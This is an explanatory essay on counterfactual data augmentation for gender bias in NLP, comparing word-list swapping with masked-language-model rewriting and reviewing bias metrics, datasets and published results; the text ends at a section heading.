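# Gender-Counterfactual Text from Masked Language Models Compared with Word-List Swapping

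## What gender-swapped training text is for and how its effect is measured

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is a method for reducing gender bias in language systems. It adds copies of the training texts to the training set, with the gender of the people swapped and everything else unchanged. The older way to make these copies is to swap words using a fixed list, such as "she" for "he" and "actress" for "actor". Newer methods use neural networks that take the surrounding sentence into account.

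In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to predict people's occupations from short online biographies. They first removed the opening sentence of each biography, which names the job. One of their illustrations is a made-up nurse, Nancy Lee, whose biography mentions weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. These are fair clues to her job, but the text also contains "she" and "Nancy". In the collection, 90.9% of nurses are women, according to An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. Training rewards a classifier for using any word that helps predict the job, so it learns to treat "she" as evidence that someone is a nurse. It will then tend to miss nurses who are men, and women in jobs where most biographies say "he".

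### How swapped copies break the link

Suppose a training set holds 100 biographies of nurses, 90 with "she" and 10 with "he", and 100 of surgeons, 15 with "she" and 85 with "he". The surgeons' split is close to the real proportion in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data. Adding a swapped copy of every text gives the nurses 90 more biographies with "he" and 10 more with "she", for a total of 100 with each pronoun. The surgeons also end up with 100 of each.

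| Training set | Nurses, "she" / "he" | Surgeons, "she" / "he" | Share of "she" texts that are about nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 / 10 | 15 / 85 | 86% |
| Swapped copy of each text added | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 50% |
| Each text swapped with probability one half | about 50 / 50 | about 50 / 50 | about 50% |

After the change the pronoun carries no information about the job, and training gives the classifier no reason to use it.

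Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave the method its name and a definition. Let *D* be a set of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a text and *y* its correct label, and let *c* be the operation that changes gender. The augmented set is then

$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

The original text and its gender-swapped copy have the same label *y*. An unbiased system should give both the same answer, and the pairs in the augmented data are examples of this.

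The last row of the table is counterfactual data substitution (CDS), a variant that Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) proposed in *It's All in the Name*. They replace each document with its swapped version with probability one half, so the training set stays the same size. A nurse's biography then has "she" with probability one half, whatever pronoun it had before, and about 50 of 100 such biographies will have "she". They objected to adding swapped copies because duplication makes nearly every word count even, so that hardly any word occurs exactly once, and the vocabulary is too small for the length of the text. Natural language does not have these properties, and they preferred not to use such text with algorithms designed for natural language. The concern is reasonable, but Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, point out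 that nobody had shown that it matters in practice.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the usual two-sided CDA from a one-sided form, which continues a model's training on the swapped copies alone. In the example, those copies would contain 10 nurses with "she" and 90 with "he", reversing the original skew. One-sided CDA only makes sense as a corrective for a model already trained on the original text.

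### What a good counterfactual has to do

The arithmetic holds only if the gender-swapped copies are sound. For example, "Maria taught herself to sew before she became an actress. Her brother Paul drove her to her first audition" should become "David taught himself to sew before he became an actor. His brother Paul drove him to his first audition."

The name, the pronouns, the reflexive "herself" and the role noun "actress" have all changed because they all refer to Maria. If the rewrite misses one of them, the text contradicts itself and the leftover word still indicates the original gender. Paul keeps his name and is still a brother, and the sewing and the audition also stay the same. The task label must also remain true. The label "performer", for example, fits David as well as it fitted Maria. Lu and colleagues assume that the label stays true for any properly made copy, and this assumption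 is mostly safe for occupations. It is less safe for a comment that insults a woman for being a woman, because the same comment about a man may be a different insult or not an insult at all.

Not every method meets the requirement to leave other people alone. The simplest intervention in Lu and colleagues swaps every gendered word, so Paul would become a sister. The Perturber, a 2022 rewriting model by Qian and colleagues, changes only the references to one chosen person. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) quotes an example in which the Perturber turns a leader called Torii into Tara, with "she" and "her", and leaves the leader's "men" as men.

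The narrow rewrite isolates one person's gender and disturbs fewer facts, but it can leave other gender cues in place. If a nurse's biography mentions "her husband", the narrow rewrite gives "his husband", so "husband" appears in both copies. If the word was more common in nurses' biographies than in surgeons', it remains so. De-Arteaga and colleagues found "husband" among the words that seemed to stand in for gender after they had deleted names and pronouns. Swapping everybody's gender changes "husband" to "wife" in the copy, which removes that cue but also alters people the text is not about. The case for the broad swap is stronger when the aim is to reduce bias in a classifier, while the narrow one suits questions about a particular person.

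### Masked language models and the word "her"

The word "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example "her teacher was proud of her", which should become "his teacher was proud of him". A word list that allows only one replacement for "her" will get one of the two pronouns wrong.

A masked language model is a neural network that learns by filling in blanks. *BERT* (2018), which presented the best-known model of this kind, illustrates the training with the sentence "my dog is hairy". The procedure hides "hairy", and the model must predict it from the other words. Training selects about 15% of the words or word pieces in each batch for prediction. It usually replaces a selected word with a blank, but sometimes it substitutes a random word ("my dog is apple") or leaves the word unchanged.

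The model uses the words on both sides of the blank, whereas GPT-type models use only the words before it. In a gender swap, "her" should become "him" in "The surgeon thanked her" but "his" in "The surgeon thanked her assistant". The two sentences are identical up to "her", so the correct choice depends on whether "assistant" follows.

Choosing whether to replace "her" with "him" or "his" does not require a neural network. Lu and colleagues did it with part-of-speech tags, which mark each "her" as an object or a possessive. Masked language models have to be justified by harder problems, such as names missing from the word list and words with two meanings.

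These models can also introduce bias, because they learned from the same sort of text that made the classifier biased. In Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, BERT completes the sentence "This man works as a ..." with lawyer, carpenter, doctor, waiter and mechanic as its top answers. For "This woman works as a ..." they are nurse, waitress, teacher, maid and prostitute. A system that masked words freely could therefore put stereotypes back into the text meant to counter them.

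### The two rate gaps

The most direct check on a classifier is to compare its errors for women and men. Let *Y* be the correct answer, with 1 for "surgeon" and 0 for anything else, let *Ŷ* be the classifier's answer, and let *G* be the person's gender. The true positive rate is the share of real surgeons whom the classifier recognises, and the gap is the difference between the genders:

$$\text{TPR gap} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=\text{female}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=\text{male})$$

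The false positive rate is the share of people who are not surgeons but whom the classifier calls surgeons:

$$\text{FPR gap} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=\text{female}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=\text{male})$$

De-Arteaga and colleagues provide a real example of the first. Their simplest classifier, based only on which words occur in a biography, correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. If a recruiter used the classifier to draw up a shortlist from 1,000 such surgeons, it would include about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6%.

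The second gap concerns people who are not surgeons. If the classifier wrongly labels 10 of 500 such women and 30 of 500 such men as surgeons, the false positive rates are 2% and 6%, and the gap is −4 points. When both gaps are zero, the classifier meets a standard called equalised odds, but it may still be a poor classifier. One that recognised only 30% of surgeons of either gender would have no true positive rate gap, so the gaps mean little unless accuracy is reported too.

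Averages over many occupations can mislead too. If a classifier favours women by 20 points for nurses and men by 20 points for surgeons, the mean gap is zero. A common remedy is to use the root mean square, the square root of the average squared gap, which here is 20. For Llama-3.1, a language model from Meta, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports an overall gap of 6.05 points on the biographies but a root mean square across occupations of 28.50.

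Most experiments that compare rewriting methods by these gaps use two collections of text. One is Bias in Bios, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which has 397,340 English biographies from the Common Crawl web archive. The biographies cover 28 occupations, and each person's gender is inferred from the pronouns. The collection is still in use, for example in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), which tests 16 open language models on a sample of 30,000 biographies.

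The other collection is the Jigsaw toxicity data, named after the Google unit that prepared it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes nearly 2 million public comments that human raters scored for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that would make someone want to leave a discussion. For 450,000 of them, raters also recorded which identities the comment mentions. The gender labels therefore describe the people mentioned in the comments, not their authors. About 8% of the comments count as toxic, according to the figures in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023).

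Toxicity classifiers usually output a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a comment counts as toxic. Both gaps can change with that choice, so Borkan and colleagues proposed measures that average over all cut-offs. Tokpo and Calders's studies of gender rewriting report the gaps without this averaging. Those studies also simplify the biographies to two labels, mostly male and mostly female occupations, and sample the training data to strengthen the correlation between gender and label. This makes any improvement easier to see, but its size may not carry over to less skewed data.

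### Bias inside a model and bias in its decisions

The rate gaps measure extrinsic bias, which is bias in a system's decisions on a task. Intrinsic bias is bias in the model's internal associations, before it is applied to a task. Word vectors are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, and the usual test for intrinsic bias in them is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether words like "engineer" lie closer to "he" than to "she". Other tests check whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite.

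Intrinsic tests are quick to run, but their results don't reliably predict bias in a task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT with task bias over several tasks and languages and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, partly because the two kinds of test measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with both tests built on the same words. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, but there was still little or none for hate speech detection. The results also depend on the dataset. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure that had tracked task bias closely had almost no correlation with it (an *r*² of 0.025) when computed on a different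 dataset.

Studies of newer language models give mixed evidence on whether a model's internal associations predict bias in its outputs. An and colleagues put 470 first names into the same biographies and asked four models for the occupation. Llama-3.1 labelled one biography "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Margarete. How feminine a name was in the model's internal representation partly predicted such shifts, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.76 in two of the models, but this measure missed the bias for nurses. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used Chilean surnames to study social class in eight current models. Most strongly associated certain surnames with high status, but the strength of the association did not reliably predict whether a model favoured those surnames in its decisions. Eight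 models are too few to rule out a link. Still, better word vectors are weak evidence that a rewriting method will make a classifier fairer, so the classifier has to be tested directly.

### Cues that swapping leaves in place

A biography can signal gender without gendered words, for example by naming a women's college. Suppose that 20 of 100 nurses' biographies and 2 of 100 surgeons' biographies mention one such college. A good rewrite changes the person's gender and keeps the college. After augmentation adds a rewritten copy of each biography, 40 of 200 nurse texts and 4 of 200 surgeon texts mention the college, which is still a ratio of ten to one. Any feature that the rewriting leaves unchanged keeps exactly the same relation to the label. The copies do place "he" beside the college, so the college no longer predicts the pronoun within the training data. But the real people who went there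 are women, and mentioning the college will still make the classifier more likely to label them "nurse".

De-Arteaga and colleagues came close to measuring how much such cues matter. They deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies. This narrowed the gaps and hardly changed accuracy, but large gaps remained for some occupations. A separate classifier still predicted the person's gender correctly from the stripped text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the words it used, such as "mother" and "woman", are obviously gendered, and a thorough swap would catch them. The rest may reflect differences between men and women in their specialisms within a job or in how they describe themselves. So many words correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

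Their experiment also gives a reason to prefer swapping to deletion. A neural classifier trained on the stripped biographies gave the word "she" more weight, when it appeared in the input, than did a classifier trained on biographies with pronouns. The first classifier's word vectors came from ordinary web text and already linked "she" to other words, and nothing in its training discouraged it from using that link. Training on augmented data does discourage this, because it pairs "she" and "he" with the same label.

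De-Arteaga and colleagues also swapped the pronouns and titles in the test biographies, with first names removed, and found that the predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. Augmentation directly targets this rate and could in principle bring it to zero. The true positive rate gap could remain even then, because it compares real women with real men, whose biographies differ in more than pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish what a classifier would predict if a biography used the other gender's words from what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. Answering the second question would mean changing everything else that goes with gender, including the college the person attended.

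## Swapping words from a list, and the errors it makes

A word-list swapper looks up each word of a text in a table of gendered pairs and replaces any word it finds there with its partner. Three research groups refined this procedure in 2018 and 2019. They had little trouble with pronouns and put most of their effort into names.

### The pairs and two safeguards

Lu and colleagues picked their word pairs by hand. Hall Maudslay and colleagues count 124 pairs, including "he" and "she", "waiter" and "waitress", and "stags" and "hinds". A naive version of the method swaps these words wherever they occur. A grammatical version also uses part-of-speech tags to choose between "him" and "his", and coreference, the links between words that refer to the same person, to leave some words unchanged. If "she" and "queen" refer to someone the text also calls Elizabeth, neither word changes, because "King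 Elizabeth" would make no sense.

Lu and colleagues tried this on two coreference systems and a language model. To measure bias in the coreference systems they wrote 20 template sentences, such as "The [job] ran because he was late", and filled them with more than 60 jobs. A coreference system gives each possible link between two phrases a score *s*. The bias for a job *o* is the average difference between its score with "he" and its score with "she" over the templates *t*:

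$$B(o) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[s(t, o, \text{he}) - s(t, o, \text{she})\right]$$

The overall figure is the average absolute value of *B(o)* across jobs, so that opposite biases do not cancel out. For the language model, *s* is the log-probability of the job after openings like "He is a" and "She is a".

| System | Training data | Bias | Performance on the original test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coreference system | Original | 3.00 | F1 67.20 |
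| | With grammatical swaps | 1.03 | F1 67.40 |
| Second coreference system | Original | 2.95 | F1 69.10 |
| | With grammatical swaps | 0.93 | F1 69.02 |
| Language model | Original | 0.054 | Perplexity 83.39 |
| | With grammatical swaps | 0.029 | Perplexity 84.03 |
| | With naive swaps | 0.008 | Perplexity 83.63 |

F1 is an accuracy score out of 100. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Augmentation removed about two-thirds of the bias in both coreference systems and hardly changed their accuracy. In the first system, removing the gender component from the word vectors instead reduced bias by only 32%, while using both methods reduced it by 83%. In the second system, some combinations that adjusted the vectors after training overcorrected, leaving a bias towards women about as large as the original bias towards men.

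The naive swaps removed 85% of the language model's bias, but the more careful grammatical swaps removed only 46%. Part of the reason is that Lu and colleagues built their bias test with the naive swap, so training on naive swaps is close to training for the test. The rule about names probably also made the grammatical swaps less effective. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive". Since "he" refers to Tom, the rule leaves it unchanged, and the copy is the same as the original. The training set then links "he" to "executive" twice instead of once. The language model's training text came from Wikipedia, where many of the people are named, so the rule must have blocked a lot of swaps.

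### Placeholders instead of names

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, developed gender swapping independently. They used a named entity recogniser, a program that finds the names of people, places and organisations, and replaced each name with a code that stays the same throughout a document. "John went to his house" becomes "E1 went to her house", so no name contradicts the pronoun.

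They also compiled the list in a better way, by showing crowdworkers every distinct phrase that annotators had marked in the development set of OntoNotes, a standard coreference corpus. Five workers judged each phrase and rewrote the gendered ones for the other gender. Comparing the phrases before and after editing gave the swap rules, such as "mother" to "father". When workers disagreed, the most frequent edit was used, except for "her", which a part-of-speech tagger again handled. A list made this way covers the words that occur in the corpus, including those a researcher might not have thought of.

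Zhao and colleagues tested the result on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people identified only by their jobs. They compared F1 on sentences where the right answer fits the stereotype with F1 on sentences where it contradicts the stereotype. For a neural system, the gap on the harder type of sentence was 26.6 points. Placeholders alone reduced the gap to 21.3 points, and adding the swapped texts reduced it to 5.9. With less biased word vectors as well, it fell to 1.1. Accuracy on OntoNotes fell from 67.7 to 66.3, and nearly all of that loss came from the placeholders, which lowered it to 66.4 before any swapping.

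So hiding names lowers accuracy somewhat. Tokpo and Calders also object that real texts contain names, and training without swapped names doesn't teach a system to stop treating "John" as a clue.

### The names intervention

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swap first names. Their names intervention pairs each common name with a fixed partner of the other gender, using United States Social Security Administration counts of first names for people born after 1879.

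Poorly matched names can cause two problems. If the list paired Taylor, a name both men and women have, with John, a man called Taylor would become John while his pronouns changed to "she". If it paired James, which is very common, with Sybil, which is rare, most of the Sybils in the new corpus would be former Jameses in texts about men, and "Sybil" would become a new sign of a masculine context. Paired names should therefore be about equally common and about equally specific to their gender.

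The method plots each name as a point. One coordinate is how often people of the name's main gender have it, and the other is how often people of the other gender do. Names that are close together on the plot match on both criteria. If *x* is a name's point and *π* assigns each male name *m* a different female name, the task is to find the assignment with the smallest total distance:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{m} \lVert x_m - x_{\pi(m)} \rVert$$

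Pairing each name in turn with the nearest unpaired name of the other gender doesn't always give the smallest total distance. Suppose James is 1 unit from Mary and 2 from Linda, while John is 2 from Mary and 4 from Linda (invented distances). Pairing the closest two first, James and Mary, leaves John with Linda, for a total of 5. Pairing James with Linda and John with Mary gives 4. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm from 1955, finds the pairing with the smallest total, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues applied it to the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender.

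Some names, such as Rose, Amber and Mark, are also ordinary words. A named entity recogniser identifies which uses are names, and only those are swapped. Because names now change along with the pronouns, the rule that protected Elizabeth and Tom is no longer needed.

### What swapping names did to direct and indirect bias

The experiment compared word vectors trained on English Gigaword (news text) and Wikipedia after each treatment. WEAT measured bias as an effect size *d*, where zero means no bias. On Gigaword, the association of men with maths and women with art had a *d* of 1.32 in untreated vectors. Swapping with the plain pair list reduced it to 0.67, but adding the rule about names gave 1.16, which fits the complaint about Tom. Swapping names as well, with substitution instead of duplication, gave −0.19. The reductions were smaller on Wikipedia, from 1.64 untreated to 1.58 with the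 plain list and 1.05 with name swapping and substitution. Across all the tests, swapping names and using substitution gave an average of 0.95, compared with 1.39 for the best variant that didn't swap names.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues were more interested in indirect bias, associations between words that aren't openly gendered. "Football" and "business" may lie close together only because both occur near words for men. To detect this, they took the 1,000 most gender-biased words in the untreated vectors and checked whether these words still fell into a male and a female cluster after treatment. Their purity score is 1 when the clusters separate perfectly by gender. Substitution that included names lowered the score to 0.420 on Gigaword and 0.609 on Wikipedia, reductions of 58% and 39%. Swapping without names did not remove indirect bias. Editing the vectors directly did not remove it either,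 even with the same 5,000 names, and reduced the score by 11% and 1%.

That is good evidence that names matter, and that swapping them in the text helps, not just knowing them. But plenty of gender information survived. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the originally biased words still assigned the other Wikipedia words to the right gender 88.9% of the time. Hall Maudslay and colleagues add that some indirect associations should survive, such as the one between "engineer" and "car", which are related whatever their links to men.

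The vectors also remained useful. Their correlation with human judgements of word similarity on Gigaword fell only from 0.385 to 0.380. Swapping improved accuracy on legitimate gender analogies, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", while editing the vectors raised the error rate on them from 9.3% to 27.1%.

### The errors on record

Tokpo and Calders ran the names intervention on Bias in Bios and the Jigsaw comments and published some of the output. The last row of this table comes from their FairFlow experiments, and the other rows come from their 2023 study.

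| Kind of error | Original | After swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Word with a second sense | "Amy received her Bachelor of Science" | "Frank received his Spinster of Science" |
| Word not on the list | Laura, "teaching herself" | Anthony, "teaching herself" |
| Title not on the list | "Ms. Eddo-Lodge", later "the woman" | "Ms. Eddo-Lodge", later "the man" |
| Name left unchanged | "When he was just a kid, Mark" | "When she was just a kid, Mark" |
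| One person, two spellings | Christina, later Kristina | Joe, later Gilbert |

Neither study reports how often such errors happen. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) does so for a simple dictionary method, which got 22 of 500 checked sentences wrong, or 4.4%. Most of the errors were mismatches between a name and a pronoun, as when the baseball player Onelki Garcia became "she". Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. Longer texts are more likely to contain an error. At the 4.4% rate, a five-sentence biography would have about a 20% chance of containing at least one, if errors were independent.

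Some errors occur because the list is missing words. It lacks the pair "himself" and "herself", so a swapped biography can say that someone "prides himself on her hands-on approach". Adding the pair would fix every such error. "Ms." needs a one-way entry, from "Ms." to "Mr.", because "Mr." already changes to "Mrs.". Other gaps are harder to fill. Swapping "Miss" would fix the example of the beauty queen who becomes "he" but keeps the title Miss Earth, but it could also change the verb "miss". The swapper also left "feminist" unchanged in one of the comments, and that word has no male counterpart.

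The missing reflexive is a fault in one list, apparently an oversight, but Tokpo and Calders use the resulting error, "herself" beside "Anthony", as a leading example of what is wrong with word lists in general. Comparing a neural rewriter with the unrepaired list makes it easier for the rewriter to do better.

Adding entries to the list can't fix errors on words with two senses, such as "bachelor". Replacing "bachelor" with "spinster" is right for an unmarried man but wrong for a degree, and replacing "masters" with "mistresses" is wrong in "Masters of Architecture". Applied literally, the list would also turn a river dam into a "sire", the governor of a state into a "matron", and "Oh my god" into "Oh my goddess".

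A simple remedy is to delete the worst pairs from the list. In professional biographies, nearly every "bachelor" refers to a degree, so removing that pair would prevent many errors and lose very few correct swaps. A rule could also leave "bachelor" unchanged before "of". But someone has to notice each problem first, and when both senses of a word are common, as with "host", deleting the pair leaves real gender cues unswapped. The right choice for these words depends on the surrounding sentence, which a masked language model can use to flag a word that does not fit and propose another.

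Tokpo and Calders attribute the error with Mark to a missing name, but more likely the entity recogniser did not tag it as a name, or the swapping program skipped that step. Mark is a very common American name, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues themselves mention it as one that doubles as a noun. If so, a longer list would not help with Mark. It would help with Onelki, though no list will ever hold every name. Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is American and leaves out nicknames.

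The outcome for Christina and Kristina has a different cause. The method pairs each spelling of a name with its own replacement, so a biography that spells its subject's name two ways appears to describe two different men after the swap. Preventing this requires a way to tell that both names refer to one person.

Even a correct swap can change the generation or ethnic origin that a name suggests, because the method matches names only by frequency and gender specificity. In one published example, Ryan becomes Shirley, a name most Americans would associate with a much older person.

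"Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so a list that always turned it into "him" would produce "kissed him friend's cheek". Part-of-speech tags largely prevent this error, and later projects routinely use them, including *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023). The other direction is also ambiguous, since "his" can become "her" or "hers". *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) always uses "her", on the grounds that cases needing "hers" are rare enough to ignore.

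All of this concerns English. Plain swapping produces ungrammatical sentences in languages such as Spanish because articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun, as *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) points out.

### Which errors spoil the training data

Absurd errors such as "Spinster of Science" are probably not the most damaging, at least for a classifier. The phrase appears in the swapped copies of both men's and women's biographies, so it carries no information about gender. The label stays correct and real biographies will not contain the phrase, so the error just adds some noise. It is more serious for a model that generates text, since the model might reproduce it.

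A leftover "herself" does more harm because it keeps its old link to the job. Suppose "herself" appears in 20 of 100 nurses' biographies and 2 of 100 surgeons', and "himself" in 2 of the nurses' and 15 of the surgeons'. If the swapper ignores both words, "herself" stays ten times as common in the nurse texts as in the surgeon texts, just as the name of the women's college did. If the list includes the pair, each word appears in 22 of the 200 nurse texts and 17 of the 200 surgeon texts in the augmented set. The two words are then equally common within each job, so the classifier gains nothing by telling them apart. Names that the swapper leaves unchanged also keep their link to the job.

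Some correct pairs on a list may also reinforce the gender bias that swapping is meant to reduce. Hall Maudslay and colleagues criticise the pair "manager" and "manageress". Most people now use "manager" for either gender, so swapping it for "manageress" teaches a model that a manager is a man. The researchers suggest that "murderer" and "murderess" may have the same effect.

### What a word list does well

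Swapping words from a list requires no training and very little computing power, so it can be used on a corpus the size of Wikipedia. The same input always gives the same output. Anyone can read the list and, by comparing a text with its swapped copy, trace each change to an entry. Deleting a wrong entry removes every error it caused.

Neural rewriters lack some of these properties. Tokpo and Calders's 2023 model changed a cookbook's title from "Eat This Again" to "Eat That Again", an edit unrelated to gender. In 2024 Tokpo and Calders found that ChatGPT produced good rewrites but was expensive to run on large collections and tended to skip some names, especially those of public figures. They thought better instructions might fix this inconsistency. Leaving a public figure's name unchanged can be useful where facts matter. The cost of such models is likely to keep changing, so a list's more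 lasting advantage is that its behaviour is easy to predict and check.

The contrast is less sharp for the best word-list methods, because they also rely on statistical programs that use context. The names intervention depends on an entity recogniser, and choosing between "him" and "his" depends on a tagger. Both programs make mistakes, and the example of Mark suggests that these may account for some of the errors that critics blame on the list.

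### Adding copies of only some texts

Full augmentation doubles the training set by copying every text, even those that mention nobody's gender and so come out unchanged. In *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, Sobhani and Delany (2024) copy only the texts that seem to be about a man or a woman, a method they call Gender-Selective CDA. Their program searches for grammatical patterns that contain a gendered word, such as a subject ("that guy") or a pronoun and a noun ("her choice"). It does not recognise names, so it skips a text whose only gender cue is "Laura".

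They trained BERT classifiers to detect offensive posts in three collections. Each gap in the table is the share of posts about women that the classifier gets right minus the share for posts about men, in percentage points. Accuracy is the average over the two classes.

| Collection | Training data | Gap, offensive posts | Gap, inoffensive posts | Accuracy | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
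| Waseem and Hovy tweets | Original | 9.3 | −8.6 | 82.7% | 13,000 |
| | Full CDA | 7.2 | −5.0 | 81.1% | 26,000 |
| | Selective CDA | 3.9 | −6.0 | 82.3% | 16,000 |
| Davidson tweets | Original | 2.0 | −8.3 | 93.0% | 20,000 |
| | Full CDA | 2.4 | −7.5 | 92.8% | 38,000 |
| | Selective CDA | 2.1 | −5.3 | 92.7% | 24,000 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Original | 3.3 | −10.9 | 80.8% | 28,000 |
| | Full CDA | 1.1 | −6.8 | 80.5% | 56,000 |
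| | Selective CDA | 1.7 | −3.2 | 80.8% | 36,000 |

The untreated classifiers correctly flagged a larger share of the offensive posts about women than of those about men, but also wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless ones. The selective method left a smaller gender gap than full augmentation in four of six comparisons. It enlarged the training set by only 20% to 30% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The figures are averages over three random splits of the data, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

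Leaving out copies of texts with no recognised gender can reduce bias further. One likely reason is that the classifier then gets more of its training from balanced pairs. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, about 3,000 of the 13,000 training texts had a recognised gender. Full augmentation doubles everything, so those texts and their copies make up 23% of the new set. Selective augmentation doubles only those texts, which raises their share to 38%.

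Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, choose copies by how much a partly trained classifier reacts to the swap. After one pass through the data, they feed it a text and its swapped copy and measure the distance between the two outputs:

$$GE(s) = \lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert_2$$

Here *s* is the original, *s′* the swapped copy, and *f* the classifier's raw output scores. A text without gendered words scores zero. One insult containing "king" scored 0.36 when the word became "queen", so the classifier was relying on gender and the copy is useful for training. The new training set consists of a random share of the originals and the highest-scoring copies.

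Zayed and colleagues tested this method with BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on one collection of sexist tweets and two of toxic comments. On all three, the method scored better on their fairness measures than either full augmentation or substitution, while using at most half as many texts as full augmentation. According to the appendix of *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, the best setting for BERT on the Wikipedia comments kept 30% of the originals and 10% of the copies, which together make up a fifth of the fully augmented set.

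The loss in AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, was never more than 3% because Zayed and colleagues made that limit a condition of their search. For each way of ranking the texts, they tried 18 combinations of shares and reported the fairest one within the limit, whereas full augmentation and substitution had one setting each. Fairness was already high at the start, at roughly 0.96 to 0.98 out of 1 on their main measure, so there was little room to improve. That measure compares a classifier's answers on artificial sentences before and after a gender swap, which is very close to what the training data teaches. It does not show whether the classifier treats real comments about men and women more equally.

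## Finding and repairing bad swaps with masked language models

Word-list swapping turns "Bachelor of Science" into "Spinster of Science" because it doesn't account for context. A masked language model does, but hiding every gendered word and letting the model fill the gaps doesn't work on its own, because the model supplies likely words, which often have the original gender. Tokpo and Calders's 2023 and 2024 systems therefore keep a word list and use language models to correct its output.

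### Why a filled blank tends to keep the old gender

Suppose a program hides one word in "Maria taught [blank] to sew before she became an actress". BERT uses the visible words to give every word in its vocabulary a probability, and "herself" should get the highest, because "Maria", "she" and "actress" are all feminine. The calculation doesn't include the gender that the new text is supposed to have.

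A first name alone can be enough to determine which pronoun the model predicts. The training data for *GRADIEND* (2025), a method for finding features such as gender inside a neural network, consist of sentences with a slot for a name, a slot for "he" or "she", and no other gendered pronouns. Of 83,772 candidates taken from books, the procedure kept only the 27,031 (about a third) in which BERT confidently predicted the matching pronoun for every name tried. In the rest, BERT failed for at least one name, so a name doesn't always determine the prediction. But a biography usually contains several gender cues, and any that a swap leaves in place can still influence the words the model fills in.

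Researchers working on sentiment met a related problem. *Contextual Augmentation* (2018) gives the example "the actors are fantastic", from a set of texts labelled positive or negative. If a language model replaces "fantastic" using only the context, it often gives high probability to "bad" and "terrible" as well as "good", and the new sentence may contradict its label. The proposed remedy is to make the label an input too, so that the model estimates

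$$P(w \mid y, \text{context}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad P(w \mid \text{context})$$

where *w* is the missing word and *y* the label. *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (2018) applies the same idea to BERT. It takes the part of the input that normally marks which of two text segments a word belongs to and uses it to carry the label. For a gender swap, *y* would be the target gender. Such a model would still have to overcome the context, which in the sentiment example leaves both answers open but in a text about Maria favours one of them.

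### Why the blanks may disagree

Hiding all the gendered words at once removes those cues but creates another difficulty, because BERT fills each blank separately. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, point out that BERT's training treats the hidden words as independent of one another once the visible words are known. For two hidden words this means

$$P(w_1, w_2 \mid \text{context}) \approx P(w_1 \mid \text{context}) \times P(w_2 \mid \text{context})$$

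Suppose that in "[blank] is a nurse, and [blank] enjoys the work", BERT assigns a total probability of 60% to women's names and 40% to men's names in the first blank, and 60% to "she" and 40% to "he" in the second (invented figures). If a program draws each word independently with these probabilities, the name and the pronoun disagree 48% of the time. Choosing the most likely word for each blank can also produce a mismatch, because the 60% may be spread over so many women's names that the most likely single name is John. The result is then "John is a nurse, and she enjoys the work".

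A program can avoid such clashes by filling the blanks one at a time, so that each new word depends on those already chosen. This makes the text more likely to be consistent, but the first word chosen sets the gender, and the model again picks it by likelihood.

### A classifier to push the filler

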